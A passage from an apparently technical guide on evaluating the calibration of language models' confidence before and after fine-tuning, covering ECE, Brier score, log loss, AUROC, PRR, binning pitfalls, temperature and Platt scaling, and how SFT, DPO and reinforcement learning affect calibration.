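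| Stated confidence | The model's own figure | 0.603 | 0.279 |
| PHSV | Hidden state of one step at a time | 0.598 | 0.197 |

ETTIN discriminated best and ETTIN-HGA was best calibrated. Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe a persistent trade-off between discrimination and calibration, with no method best at both. ETTIN-HGA came close, with an AUROC only 0.002 below ETTIN's, a gap much smaller than the variation between models. The larger problem is that even the best AUROC, 0.67, is low. Given one right and one wrong answer, the best estimator would assign higher confidence to the wrong one about a third of the time. More elaborate designs did not reliably help, and nearly every method was poorly calibrated on one of the medical datasets.

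The benchmark is limited as a test of stated confidence because the other estimators learned from thousands of graded answers, while the stated figures were used uncorrected. Fitting a correction would probably reduce their ECE but not raise their AUROC. Stated confidence did better in experiments by Del and colleagues, where a single stated figure had an average AUROC between 0.69 and 0.74 depending on the subject, but the models, prompts and most of the questions were different. The benchmark can't rank agreement because Khanmohammadi's team left it out, as generating so many extra traces would have taken too much compute.

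### Certainty in the wording of a trace

Readers also judge a model's confidence by the wording of its trace, such as "clearly" or "wait, maybe", even when the model states no figure. Gani and colleagues tested whether that impression matches the model's internal confidence. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rate how assertive each step of a trace sounded, from 0 to 1. Its ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.88 for short hedged statements and 0.63 for longer texts.

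The researchers compared the ratings with three estimates of internal confidence. The first, DeepConf, looks at the five most likely tokens at each position:

DeepConf score = −(sum of the logarithms of the five probabilities) / 5

If one token has nearly all the probability, the other four have tiny probabilities with large negative logarithms, so the score is high. The team divided the score by 8 and capped it at 1, which puts it on a scale from 0 to 1 but doesn't make it a probability of being correct. The second estimate, RCC, combines token probabilities with hidden states and includes uncertainty from earlier steps. The third measures consistency. The model writes ten new continuations from the start of a step, keeping everything before it, and a small model judges how many fit the original step.

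Across traces, worded certainty had a rank correlation of only 0.104 with consistency, compared with 0.631 with DeepConf, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The wording of a trace therefore follows the token probabilities fairly well, but it indicates little about whether the model would take the same steps again. The paper's overall faithfulness scores are higher, at about 0.66 for consistency and 0.77 for DeepConf. The correlations are more informative, because the faithfulness scores are computed from the gap between wording and confidence at each step, and two unrelated figures that both stay near 0.7 would also score well.

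The estimators also gave different scores to the same trace. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, answered a legal question correctly but expressed uncertainty in its trace, which scored 0.565 on wording, 0.676 on DeepConf, 0.726 on RCC and 0.880 on consistency. On a story problem about where a character would look for a logbook, QwQ-32B gave a wrong answer after three steps with a consistency of 1.000, while a smaller DeepSeek model reached the right answer in 147 steps with a consistency of 0.535. Repeating one step is a narrower test than repeating the whole question, and a short wrong argument can be easier to repeat than a long correct one.

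### Choosing a method and keeping it

For a model that answers directly with a letter, the probability of that letter is adequate and takes little compute. For a model that writes a trace, combining agreement across samples with stated confidence has the best support, and two samples bring most of the benefit. If there is only enough compute for one run, a stated percentage is the practical choice. A trained classifier makes sense for a system that handles many similar questions and already has graded answers. The evidence on P(True) is thinner here. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* reports that its rank correlation with correctness on 50 GPQA questions was 0.19, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.31 for agreement, but the sample was too small to show whether the methods differ.

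The choice of method should also fit the claim. If users will see a percentage, the evaluator should test that percentage. A probe that accurately predicts which answers are right would show that the hidden states contain this information, but not that the model's output conveys it to users.

The evaluator should use the same method for both models, or a difference between methods will look like an effect of training. In the painter example, measuring agreement before fine-tuning and stated confidence afterwards would show a rise from 0.70 to 0.95 even if the model had not changed. The number of samples must also match. In the mathematics tests by Del and colleagues, averaging stated confidence over eight samples instead of one raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.81 without any training. The prompt, the scale, the temperature and the rule for grouping answers need to stay the same too, and the evaluator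 should count how many of each model's answers have no readable confidence.

The same formula can still measure different things in two models. Yaldiz and colleagues trained their SFT models to give the answer token directly, while their GRPO models reasoned first. The answer token's probability could therefore reflect doubt in the SFT models, but in the GRPO models the token mostly repeated the conclusion of the reasoning trace. Kim and Kang found that the choice of prompt affected token scores less in base models than in instruction-tuned ones. Probes have a similar problem. A probe trained on the starting model may fail on the fine-tuned one simply because fine-tuning changed the hidden states, so the evaluator should train a separate probe for each model, with the same questions and procedure.

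The result of even a carefully matched comparison can depend on how confidence is measured. Gani and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version fine-tuned on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. On difficult science questions, the assertiveness of the wording fell from 0.804 to 0.463, while DeepConf, which is based on token probabilities, rose from 0.739 to 0.787. An evaluator who used only one of these measures would miss that the other moved in the opposite direction, so it helps to apply at least two methods to both models.

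## Scoring calibration

With a confidence figure and a grade for every answer, an evaluator can compute a calibration score. Several scores are in common use, and fine-tuning can improve one while leaving another unchanged. Four invented models show the differences. Model A is the starting model, and the others are fine-tuned versions of it, tested on the same questions:

- Model A gets 60% of its answers right and always gives a confidence of 0.95.
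- Model B gets 80% right and still always gives 0.95.
- Model C gets 60% right and always gives 0.60.
- Model D gets 60% right. It gives 0.9 on half of the questions, where 90% of its answers are right, and 0.3 on the other half, where 30% are right.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

To draw a reliability diagram, the evaluator groups the answers into bins by confidence, then plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A well-calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal show overconfidence. Model A has one point, far below the diagonal, at a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.60. Model D has two points, both on the diagonal. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) notes that the diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds, so it needs a histogram of the confidences beside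 it.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in the bin / all answers) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Equal-width bins divide the scale from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, commonly 10 or 15. Equal-count bins each hold the same number of answers, so they are narrower where the model's confidences are close together. All of Model A's answers fall into one equal-width bin, so its ECE is |0.60 − 0.95| = 0.35.

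Opposite errors inside a bin can cancel. Suppose half of the answers in a bin have a confidence of 0.81 and are right 89% of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 0.89 and are right 81% of the time. The average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.85, so the bin adds nothing to ECE, even though the model is more confident in the half it gets right less often.

ECE also treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike. To isolate overconfidence, *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adds positive calibration error (PCE), the same sum taken only over the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. However, a model could reach a perfect PCE of 0 by always giving a confidence of 0.

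### Brier score and log loss

The Brier score needs no bins. With cᵢ for the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier score = (1/n) × sum of (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. At a confidence of 0.95, a right answer scores 0.0025 and a wrong one scores 0.9025. Model A gets 60% of its answers right, so its average score is 0.6 × 0.0025 + 0.4 × 0.9025 = 0.3625.

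The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets the best expected score by reporting the true chance that it is right. Suppose that chance is q and the model reports p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on p, and the squared gap is zero only if p equals q.

Applying this to a whole test gives a split that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 and that *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives step by step. Group the answers by confidence. Group k has confidence pₖ, accuracy qₖ and a share wₖ of all answers, and ȳ is the overall accuracy. Then:

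Brier score = Σ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σ wₖ(qₖ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

The first sum, reliability, is a penalty for miscalibration, so lower is better despite the name. The second sum, resolution, is large if the model's confidence divides the answers into groups with very different accuracies. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on accuracy and is highest for a model that is right half the time. The decomposition is exact if all the answers in each group have the same confidence, but bins that mix different confidences leave a small remainder.

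Uncertainty is also the Brier score of a model that always gives its average accuracy as its confidence, which makes it a natural benchmark. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast useful only if its Brier score is below its uncertainty, which means that resolution exceeds reliability.

Published Brier scores aren't always comparable. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), for instance, uses a version for multiple-choice questions that adds up the squared errors on all the options and runs from 0 to 2.

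Log loss is another proper scoring rule:

log loss = −(1/n) × sum of [yᵢ ln cᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − cᵢ)]

*Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) shows that log loss splits into the same three parts as the Brier score. The two scores differ mainly in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. The log loss for a wrong answer is 3.0 at a confidence of 0.95, 4.6 at 0.99 and infinite at 1.0, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1. If a model gives even one wrong answer with 100% confidence, the evaluator has to cap the confidence, and the choice of cap affects the result. Each such mistake has a log loss of 6.9 with a cap of 0.999 and 11.5 with a cap of 0.99999.

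### AUROC and the four models compared

AUROC is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with each tie counted as half. Model D gives a confidence of 0.9 to 75% of its right answers and 12.5% of its wrong ones. The right answer therefore has the higher confidence in 0.75 × 0.875, or about 66%, of pairs, and about 31% of pairs are ties, so AUROC is 0.66 + 0.31/2, or about 0.81. Each of the other models gives all its answers the same confidence, so every pair is a tie and AUROC is 0.5.

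| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Confidence | always 0.95 | always 0.95 | always 0.60 | 0.9 or 0.3 |
| ECE | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.3625 | 0.1825 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| – reliability | 0.1225 | 0.0225 | 0 | 0 |
| – resolution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| – uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Log loss | 1.23 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
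| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.81 |

Between Model A and Model B, ECE falls from 0.35 to 0.15 only because accuracy rose. Ma and colleagues introduced PCE partly because ECE can fall in this trivial way during reinforcement learning, but here PCE also drops from 0.35 to 0.15. The Brier score halves as well. Of that improvement, 0.10 comes from the reliability term, 0.08 from the uncertainty term and none from the resolution term, so Model B's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than Model A's. Both models' Brier scores are also higher than their uncertainty terms, so each model would have scored better with a constant confidence equal to its accuracy. Higher accuracy also lowers ECE in real training runs, and Yaldiz and colleagues attribute most of GRPO's fall in ECE to it.

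Model C is like the forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning, and *CALIBER* (2026) warns that ECE alone can be misleading for such a model. Model C is also well calibrated only on tests where it gets about 60% of the answers right. On a harder test, where it gets 40% right and still gives 0.60, its ECE would be 0.20. This dependence on the test set is one of the main objections that *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) raises to using calibration as the primary criterion for language models.

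Only Model D's confidence shows which answers are more likely to be wrong. Whether it is the best model depends on the error rate the user can accept. If the limit is 10%, Model D can answer the half of the questions where its confidence is 0.9 and leave the rest to a person, while the other three models can't answer any. If the limit is 20%, Model B can answer every question, while Model D can answer only about 60% of them. A report on calibration therefore has to include accuracy too.

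AUROC depends only on how a model's confidence ranks its answers, not on the level of confidence. If Model D gave confidences of 0.99 and 0.70 instead of 0.9 and 0.3, it would be badly overconfident but still have an AUROC of 0.81. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) considers AUROC less useful for deployment for this reason. AUROC deserves more weight in a before-and-after comparison than the paper gives it, because the level of confidence is much easier to correct afterwards than the ranking.

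AUROC can also shift because training changes which answers are wrong. If a fine-tuned model corrects many of the mistakes that the starting model was unsure about, but still reports low confidence on those questions, its AUROC can fall even though no confidence score has changed.

### Graded outputs

The scores above need answers that are simply right or wrong. A translation or a long answer often gets a grade between 0 and 1 instead. An evaluator can turn grades into right and wrong with a pass mark, but the result then depends on the pass mark. *Confident in a Confidence Score*, a 2026 paper on supervised fine-tuning, uses the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which works with the grades directly. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) describes the procedure as rejecting outputs one after another, least confident first, and tracking the average grade of those that remain. The area under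 that curve then goes into the formula

PRR = (area for the model − area for random rejection) / (area for ideal rejection − area for random rejection)

A PRR of 1 means rejecting the least confident outputs first works as well as ideal rejection, which removes the worst outputs first. A PRR of 0 means it works no better than rejecting at random, and a negative PRR means it works worse.

Suppose four translations have grades of 0.7, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4, listed from most to least confident. Keeping all four gives an average grade of 0.55. Rejecting the least confident translation raises the average to 0.60, rejecting two raises it to 0.80, and rejecting three lowers it to 0.70. Rejecting the lowest-graded translations first would give the ideal averages of 0.55, 0.67, 0.80 and 0.90, and random rejection would give an expected average of 0.55 at every step. If we measure the area under each curve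 as the sum of its four averages, the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) is (2.65 − 2.20) / (2.92 − 2.20), or about 0.63.

PRR depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving every confidence would leave it unchanged. By the usual definition it therefore measures discrimination rather than calibration, although the paper calls a high PRR good calibration.

### Bins, small samples and tied values

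ECE depends on where the bins begin and end. Suppose 50 right answers have a confidence of 0.601 and 50 wrong ones have 0.599. With bins 0.1 wide, the two groups fall into different bins and ECE is about 0.50. If the confidence of the wrong answers rises by 0.002, all 100 share a bin and ECE drops to about 0.10. The number of bins matters too. *Calibrate* (2022) includes an example with a classifier trained on breast cancer data, where going from 8 to 10 bins changed the reliability diagram considerably.

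Smooth ECE, from Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, removes the edges. Each answer's error, yᵢ − cᵢ, is spread over nearby confidence values with a bell-shaped curve K, and the measure adds up the size of the smoothed error across the scale:

smooth ECE = ∫ |(1/n) × sum of K(t, cᵢ)(yᵢ − cᵢ)| dt, for t from 0 to 1

In the example with 100 answers, smooth ECE is about 0.10 both before and after the shift. The method chooses the width of the curve from the data, so the evaluator has no bins to set. But smoothing doesn't help with Model C. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) notes that smooth ECE is also low for a model that always gives the average rate.

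A second problem is that ECE tends to be too high in small samples. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, the accuracy in each bin differs from the confidence by chance, and these differences don't cancel because ECE uses their absolute values. With 200 answers spread evenly over ten bins, such a model has an average ECE of about 0.07. The average is about 0.02 with 2,000 answers and about 0.19 with the 30 questions of an AIME test.

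In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a million tests of a perfectly calibrated image classifier, each with 200 answers and 15 equal-width bins, and found that ECE was systematically too high. They also found that equal-count bins were less biased than equal-width ones and that the best number of bins grew with sample size. In very large samples, ECE can instead be too low, because errors within a bin cancel.

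*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) points out that the bias may differ between models, which can distort a comparison. Suppose a starting model and its fine-tuned version are both perfectly calibrated. The starting model is right 95% of the time and always gives 0.95, while the fine-tuned version spreads its confidences evenly over the whole scale. On 200 questions, the starting model has an average ECE of about 0.01, since all its answers are in one large bin, while the fine-tuned version has about 0.07. An evaluator could mistake the fine-tuned version's more informative confidences for a loss of calibration.

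Better estimators reduce the bias. One kind estimates how much of the gap in each bin is due to chance and subtracts it. Roelofs and colleagues propose another, which starts with two equal-count bins and adds more until accuracy falls from one bin to the next higher-confidence bin. It then uses the last number of bins before that happened. They used each measure to choose among three correction methods for ten image classifiers. The choice matched their reference estimate's for three classifiers with standard ECE and for seven with the new measure.

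An evaluator can also estimate the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance on a particular test. The evaluator keeps each answer's confidence, randomly marks the answer right with that probability, computes ECE, and repeats this many times. If most of the simulated values lie between 0.04 and 0.09, a measured ECE of 0.06 is no evidence of miscalibration.

Equal-count bins can give the wrong ECE when many answers have the same confidence. Suppose Model C answers 200 questions, gets 120 right and gives a confidence of 0.60 every time. Its ECE should be 0. But if the data file lists the right answers first and the program splits it into ten bins of 20, six bins will be entirely right and four entirely wrong, and ECE will be 0.48. Identical values must therefore stay in the same bin. Equal-width bins avoid this error, but when nearly all confidences are above 0.99, as in the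 reasoning models that Yaldiz and colleagues tested, almost every answer falls in one bin and ECE is little more than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. Yaldiz and colleagues recommend reading the histogram, the reliability diagram and ECE together, and treating a model with tightly clustered confidences as uncalibrated for practical purposes.

A bootstrap gives an interval for the difference between two models on any of these scores. The evaluator draws questions at random from the test, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the test, then scores both models on that sample and records the difference. After a few thousand draws, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. If each model answered each question several times, the evaluator must draw whole questions, not single answers. The bootstrap doesn't remove the upward bias of ECE. *A Confidence Interval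 for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives an interval mathematically for a version of ECE based on squared gaps.

### Correcting the starting model first

The best-known correction for miscalibration is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues tested on image and document classifiers. A classifier computes a number called a logit, zₖ, for each option k and converts the logits to probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same number T first:

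confidence = the largest of exp(zₖ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

A T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it. The evaluator chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on questions kept out of the test. The options within each question keep the same ranking by probability, so the model's answers and accuracy don't change.

Guo and colleagues, using 15 bins, found that the correction lowered a large image classifier's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. ECE fell less on a set of news articles, from 8.0% to 4.1%, and rose slightly on a second set, where it was already below 1%. More flexible corrections often did worse. One that fits a matrix raised the image classifier's ECE to 25.5% because it overfitted the small set of questions used for fitting.

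The method also works without logits. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that probabilities contain enough information to give the same result. For a single confidence figure c, treating "right" and "wrong" as the two options gives

corrected confidence = c^(1/T) / (c^(1/T) + (1 − c)^(1/T))

With T at about 7.3, Model A's 0.95 becomes 0.60, which turns it into Model C. Fitting a single number therefore achieves as much as fine-tuning that produces Model C. For Model B, a T of about 2.1 changes 0.95 to 0.80, which removes its calibration error and lowers its Brier score to 0.16. The corrected Model A scores 0.24, and the difference is due entirely to accuracy. Model D needs no correction, and its AUROC of 0.81 is still far above Model A's 0.5.

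A single temperature can't move a confidence figure across 0.5. The overconfident version of Model D gives 0.70 to answers that are right only 30% of the time, so no T will repair it. Platt scaling, an older method, also shifts the figures up or down:

corrected log-odds = a × log-odds + b, where log-odds = ln(c / (1 − c))

Platt scaling with a = 0.81 and b = −1.54 changes confidences of 0.99 and 0.70 to 0.9 and 0.3. It is therefore the safer choice for stated percentages, although a confidence of exactly 0 or 1 needs a cap first.

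When each answer has a single confidence figure, neither method can change the ranking as long as a is positive, so AUROC stays the same. On multiple-choice questions with three or more options, temperature scaling can occasionally swap the order of two questions ranked by confidence. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives an example in which confidences of 0.576 and 0.512 become 0.411 and 0.428 at T = 3, but describes such cases as rare. Some other corrections reduce discrimination. In *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), histogram binning, which replaces all the confidences in a bin with one value, lowered AUROC because it erased the differences within each bin.

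A fair test of fine-tuning should therefore correct both models' confidence, fitting the correction separately for each model on the same held-out questions. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) argues that temperature scaling, one such correction, removes a major confounder when comparing the calibration of different models. If the fine-tuned model's advantage disappears after the correction, training changed only the level of confidence.

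Fitting T takes a few hundred questions and almost no computing time. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* fitted T on 300 questions for most of its tests by trying 311 values between 0.1 and 50. The model must get some of the questions wrong, because otherwise log loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the correction pushes every confidence towards 1. Mattei and Loureiro suggest preventing this by keeping T at 1 or above, so that the correction can only lower confidence.

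The uncorrected scores still matter if users will see the model's uncorrected confidence figures. A correction is also fitted to the kind of questions used to find it, and Guo and colleagues assume that the test questions come from the same distribution. The evaluation should therefore also test both models on a second set of questions, from an unfamiliar subject, with their corrections unchanged. If the fine-tuned model stays well calibrated there and the corrected starting model doesn't, training has achieved something that the correction alone could not.

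### What to report

Developers rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for recent releases in nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none. They argue that most benchmarks already supply the data the formulas need and that leaderboards should add a calibration column. One column would not be enough to separate the four models, because ECE alone does not distinguish Model C from Model D.

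A minimum report for a before-and-after comparison contains, for both models:

- accuracy
- a reliability diagram with a histogram of the confidences
- the Brier score, preferably with its three parts
- AUROC, or PRR for graded outputs
- a 95% interval for each score and for the difference between the models

A report should give the Brier score and AUROC both before and after the correction. The plots in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) are a good example for the diagram. They show the smoothed calibration curve, a grey histogram of the confidences and a cross at the model's average confidence and accuracy. A report that includes ECE should also state the type and number of bins and how the program handled ties.

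A model can have a full set of good scores and still give confidences that contradict each other. It might be 80% sure that a painter died in Paris but only 70% sure that she died in France. Matta and colleagues tested for similar logical errors and found that models gave lower confidence to the logically easier question 31% of the time. Common methods of reducing calibration error left these contradictions in place, so an evaluator who wants to treat the confidences as real probabilities has to test for contradictions separately.

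## What ordinary fine-tuning does to calibration

Most fine-tuning is meant to improve a model's answers, and it affects calibration only as a side effect. Base models are usually well calibrated when they answer directly, but the training that turns them into assistants usually makes them overconfident. Fine-tuning an assistant further can then lower its ECE, sometimes only because its accuracy rises. Much of the difference between these effects comes from what each kind of training rewards.

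### Why next-token training favours calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues explain why a model trained only to predict text might be well calibrated about its answers. They measure confidence by how much the model's 50 answers to each question agree.

Suppose that on questions where the leading answer has a share of 70%, it is right only 60% of the time. The model could reduce its training loss by making every wording of the leading answer a little less probable on those questions. More generally, take all questions with confidence c and accuracy q. Multiply the probability of each wording of the leading answer by e^w, then rescale so that all the probabilities add up to 1. The average loss changes by

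change in loss = ln(1 − c + c × e^w) − q × w

At w = 0, the slope of this expression is c − q. If confidence is higher than accuracy, a slightly negative w reduces the loss, and if it is lower, a slightly positive w does. If they are equal, no w reduces the loss. In the example, w = −0.44 moves confidence from 0.70 to 0.60 and reduces the loss by about 0.023 per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove the general result that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no reweighting of this kind would reduce its loss.

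The rest of the argument is less secure because it assumes that pretraining has already made every improvement of this kind that the model can easily learn, which has only partial theoretical support. The reweighting also has to be easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely overall, it must adjust the probabilities for its first token, before the wording is fixed. This requires an estimate, at that point, of how likely the model is to end up at "Paris", but not of whether "Paris" is correct. The researchers prove that a small addition to the network could do the reweighting if such estimates were available, but not that training would find that addition.

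The theory therefore predicts good calibration for base models that answer immediately. It doesn't predict this for models that reason first, because a model usually can't predict what answer a long calculation will reach. It also doesn't predict good calibration for models trained with RLHF, DPO or RLVR, which don't minimize cross-entropy, though these models could still be well calibrated. SFT does minimize cross-entropy, so the argument applies to it as long as the test questions resemble the training data.

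### What a reward for correct answers favours

Rewarding correct answers creates a different incentive. Consider a group of questions with two plausible answers, where A is right 60% of the time, B is right 40% of the time, and the model can't tell which case it is facing. If it answers A with probability p, then

expected reward = 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

The reward is highest at p = 1, but log loss is lowest at p = 0.6. A model that maximized the reward would give answer A in every sample and be right only 60% of the time. Its agreement would exceed its accuracy by 0.4, while a model that minimized log loss would have no gap.

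Ma and colleagues formally analyze RLVR on a single question, where the expected reward equals the total probability that the model gives to correct responses. Their proposition states that any optimal solution puts all the probability on one correct response. But the proof in their appendix shows only that such a solution earns the maximum reward, as does any other way of dividing the probability among correct responses. RLVR therefore allows a collapse onto a single response but doesn't require it.

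Full confidence harms calibration only on questions that the model gets wrong. Ma and colleagues argue that the extreme probabilities learned in training carry over to similar questions, where the same near-certain response may be incorrect. Yaldiz and colleagues describe how training could gradually produce these extreme probabilities. If a model gives the right answer a well-calibrated probability of 0.7, each reward for that answer pushes the probability higher, and nothing in the reward keeps it at 0.7.

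### Testing the theory

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2, and two factual datasets, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, after a chain of thought. Every prompt included five worked examples in the required style. They measured miscalibration with smooth ECE.

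Nearly all the base models, including those with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

The instruction-tuned models had gone through different kinds of training, so the researchers also compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one after SFT, and one after SFT and DPO. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, but the comparison covered only one model and didn't include RLVR.

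Reasoning also changed the results as predicted. On mathematics, base models were well calibrated when they answered at once but underconfident after a chain of thought, because the researchers graded only the most common answer to each question. Suppose 60% of a model's traces on every problem reach the right answer, and the rest scatter over many wrong ones. The most common answer is then always right, so accuracy is 100% while confidence is 60%. If the researchers had instead graded one random answer per question against the same confidence, the model would have looked perfectly calibrated. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K, where the problems are easier, and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

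Another experiment tested the proposed mechanism more directly. For five Qwen2.5 base models and all three answer styles, the researchers trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from the question alone. Models whose answers were easy to predict were also well calibrated. When the model used a chain of thought, the add-on predicted poorly and calibration was also poor. These results support the mechanism but don't prove it, because they cover 15 combinations of model and style on one test set.

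The theory also covers only the confidence measured by how often a model's samples agree. A model that is well calibrated in this sense may still state badly calibrated percentages, and Nakkiran's team leave that question open. They also expect exceptions on tests such as TruthfulQA, because its questions about common misconceptions don't resemble typical pretraining text.

### Instruction tuning and the chat template

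Nakkiran and colleagues cite earlier studies, including OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), showing that RLHF often harms calibration on multiple-choice questions. Later studies usually tested the tuned model with its chat template and the base model without one, so the training and the template changed together.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the effects of instruction tuning and the chat template separately in six pairs of models, two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. On MMLU, with the probability of the answer letter as confidence, instruction tuning raised average ECE by 13.1 points, and adding the template raised it by another 2.7. The Brier score also rose, by 6.5 points and then another 1.5, even though higher accuracy would normally lower it.

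The researchers then measured the models' confidence in three other ways: P(True), a stated percentage, and a phrase on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". The table shows ECE averaged over the six models.

| Confidence method | Base model | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer letter | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 |
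| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.548 | 0.608 |
| Phrase | 0.340 | 0.453 | 0.501 |

In the last three rows, instruction tuning raised ECE for every model with every method. The template raised ECE in only 12 of the 18 comparisons and lowered it in the other six. Training is therefore the main cause of the miscalibration.

The high ECE values for stated confidence are partly due to the study's design. The researchers asked the model how confident it was in each question's four options, one at a time, so three quarters of the answers it judged were wrong. A model that always stated 96% confidence would have an ECE of 0.71, which is almost exactly what the tuned 4-billion-parameter Gemma model scored.

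The drop in calibration varied widely. With the answer-letter method, Llama 3.1 70B went from an ECE of 0.057 as a base model to 0.109 when tuned and used with its template, while the small Gemma model went from 0.062 to 0.421. In all three families, the larger model was better calibrated after tuning. Each developer used its own sequence of SFT, preference training and other reinforcement learning, so the study can't show which stage worsened calibration. The Mistral comparison suggests it was preference training, but only for one model.

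### Higher confidence in the model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero's team suspected that assistants are especially confident in answers they appear to have given themselves. To test this, they showed each tuned model the same question and answer, with the answer placed either in the assistant's turn or in the user's message, and asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct.

Average confidence was higher when the answer was presented as the model's own, by 0.158 for P(True), 0.181 for stated percentages and 0.268 for phrases. ECE was also higher, by 0.098, 0.179 and 0.261 respectively. The effect on stated percentages was small for Llama 3.1 70B, at 0.015, but reached 0.354 for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model.

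To reduce overconfidence, the researchers recommend using a program to show the model its own answer as if the user had suggested it, then ask for a confidence figure. This method needs no retraining.

However, the lower ECE doesn't show that a model judges a user's answer more accurately. Because most of the answers in the test were wrong, any general drop in confidence would lower ECE. For the two stated methods, ECE fell by almost exactly as much as average confidence, which suggests the change mostly lowered confidence overall. A simple correction fitted on held-out questions might do the same.

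The effect can also distort comparisons of a model before and after fine-tuning. A base model has no assistant role, so an evaluator who asks each model about "your answer" may be testing the tuned model in the format that makes it most confident. Repeating the test with the answer presented as the user's for both models would show how much of the difference depends on the framing.

### SFT compared with reinforcement learning

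If cross-entropy favours calibration and rewards for correctness don't, SFT should produce better calibrated models than RLVR when both start from the same checkpoint. Yaldiz and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained each model with either SFT or GRPO on 500 questions from CommonsenseQA and, separately, on 500 examples from OpenAI's content-moderation dataset. They then tested the models on other examples from the same datasets and on two datasets not used in training, OpenBookQA and XSTest. They measured confidence as the probability of the answer token.

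The table shows accuracy and ECE, both in percent, for the smallest model.

| Test set | Starting model: accuracy / ECE | After SFT: accuracy / ECE | After GRPO: accuracy / ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 67.5 / 29.9 | 68.6 / 7.4 | 73.7 / 24.4 |
| OpenBookQA (unfamiliar) | 78.8 / 19.0 | 79.2 / 4.6 | 86.2 / 11.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 82.2 / 16.2 | 83.7 / 3.5 | 87.8 / 12.2 |
| XSTest (unfamiliar) | 74.9 / 23.0 | 76.0 / 11.9 | 79.8 / 20.2 |

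SFT had the lowest ECE on every test set and for every model size, while GRPO usually had the highest accuracy. GRPO also lowered ECE every time, but mostly by raising accuracy. The histograms show that the smallest model's confidence on CommonsenseQA stayed close to 100%, so when its accuracy rose by 6.2 points, its ECE fell by a similar amount, 5.5 points.

SFT improved calibration in this experiment, despite the finding that instruction tuning harms it, mainly because of the models it started with. Yaldiz and colleagues call them "base" models, but they appear to be Qwen's released assistants, which already follow instructions and write reasoning traces. The models were therefore severely overconfident before the experiment began. The study shows that a short round of SFT can correct an assistant's overconfidence, but it doesn't show that SFT improves the calibration of a model that has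 only been pretrained.

The type of SFT also matters. Yaldiz's team trained on the correct answer letter alone, with the loss

loss = −log P(correct letter | question)

The training loss here is log loss on the same probability later used as the confidence figure, so training directly improved the quantity being tested. By contrast, SFT on long example responses spreads its loss over hundreds of tokens, most of which have little to do with which answer is right.

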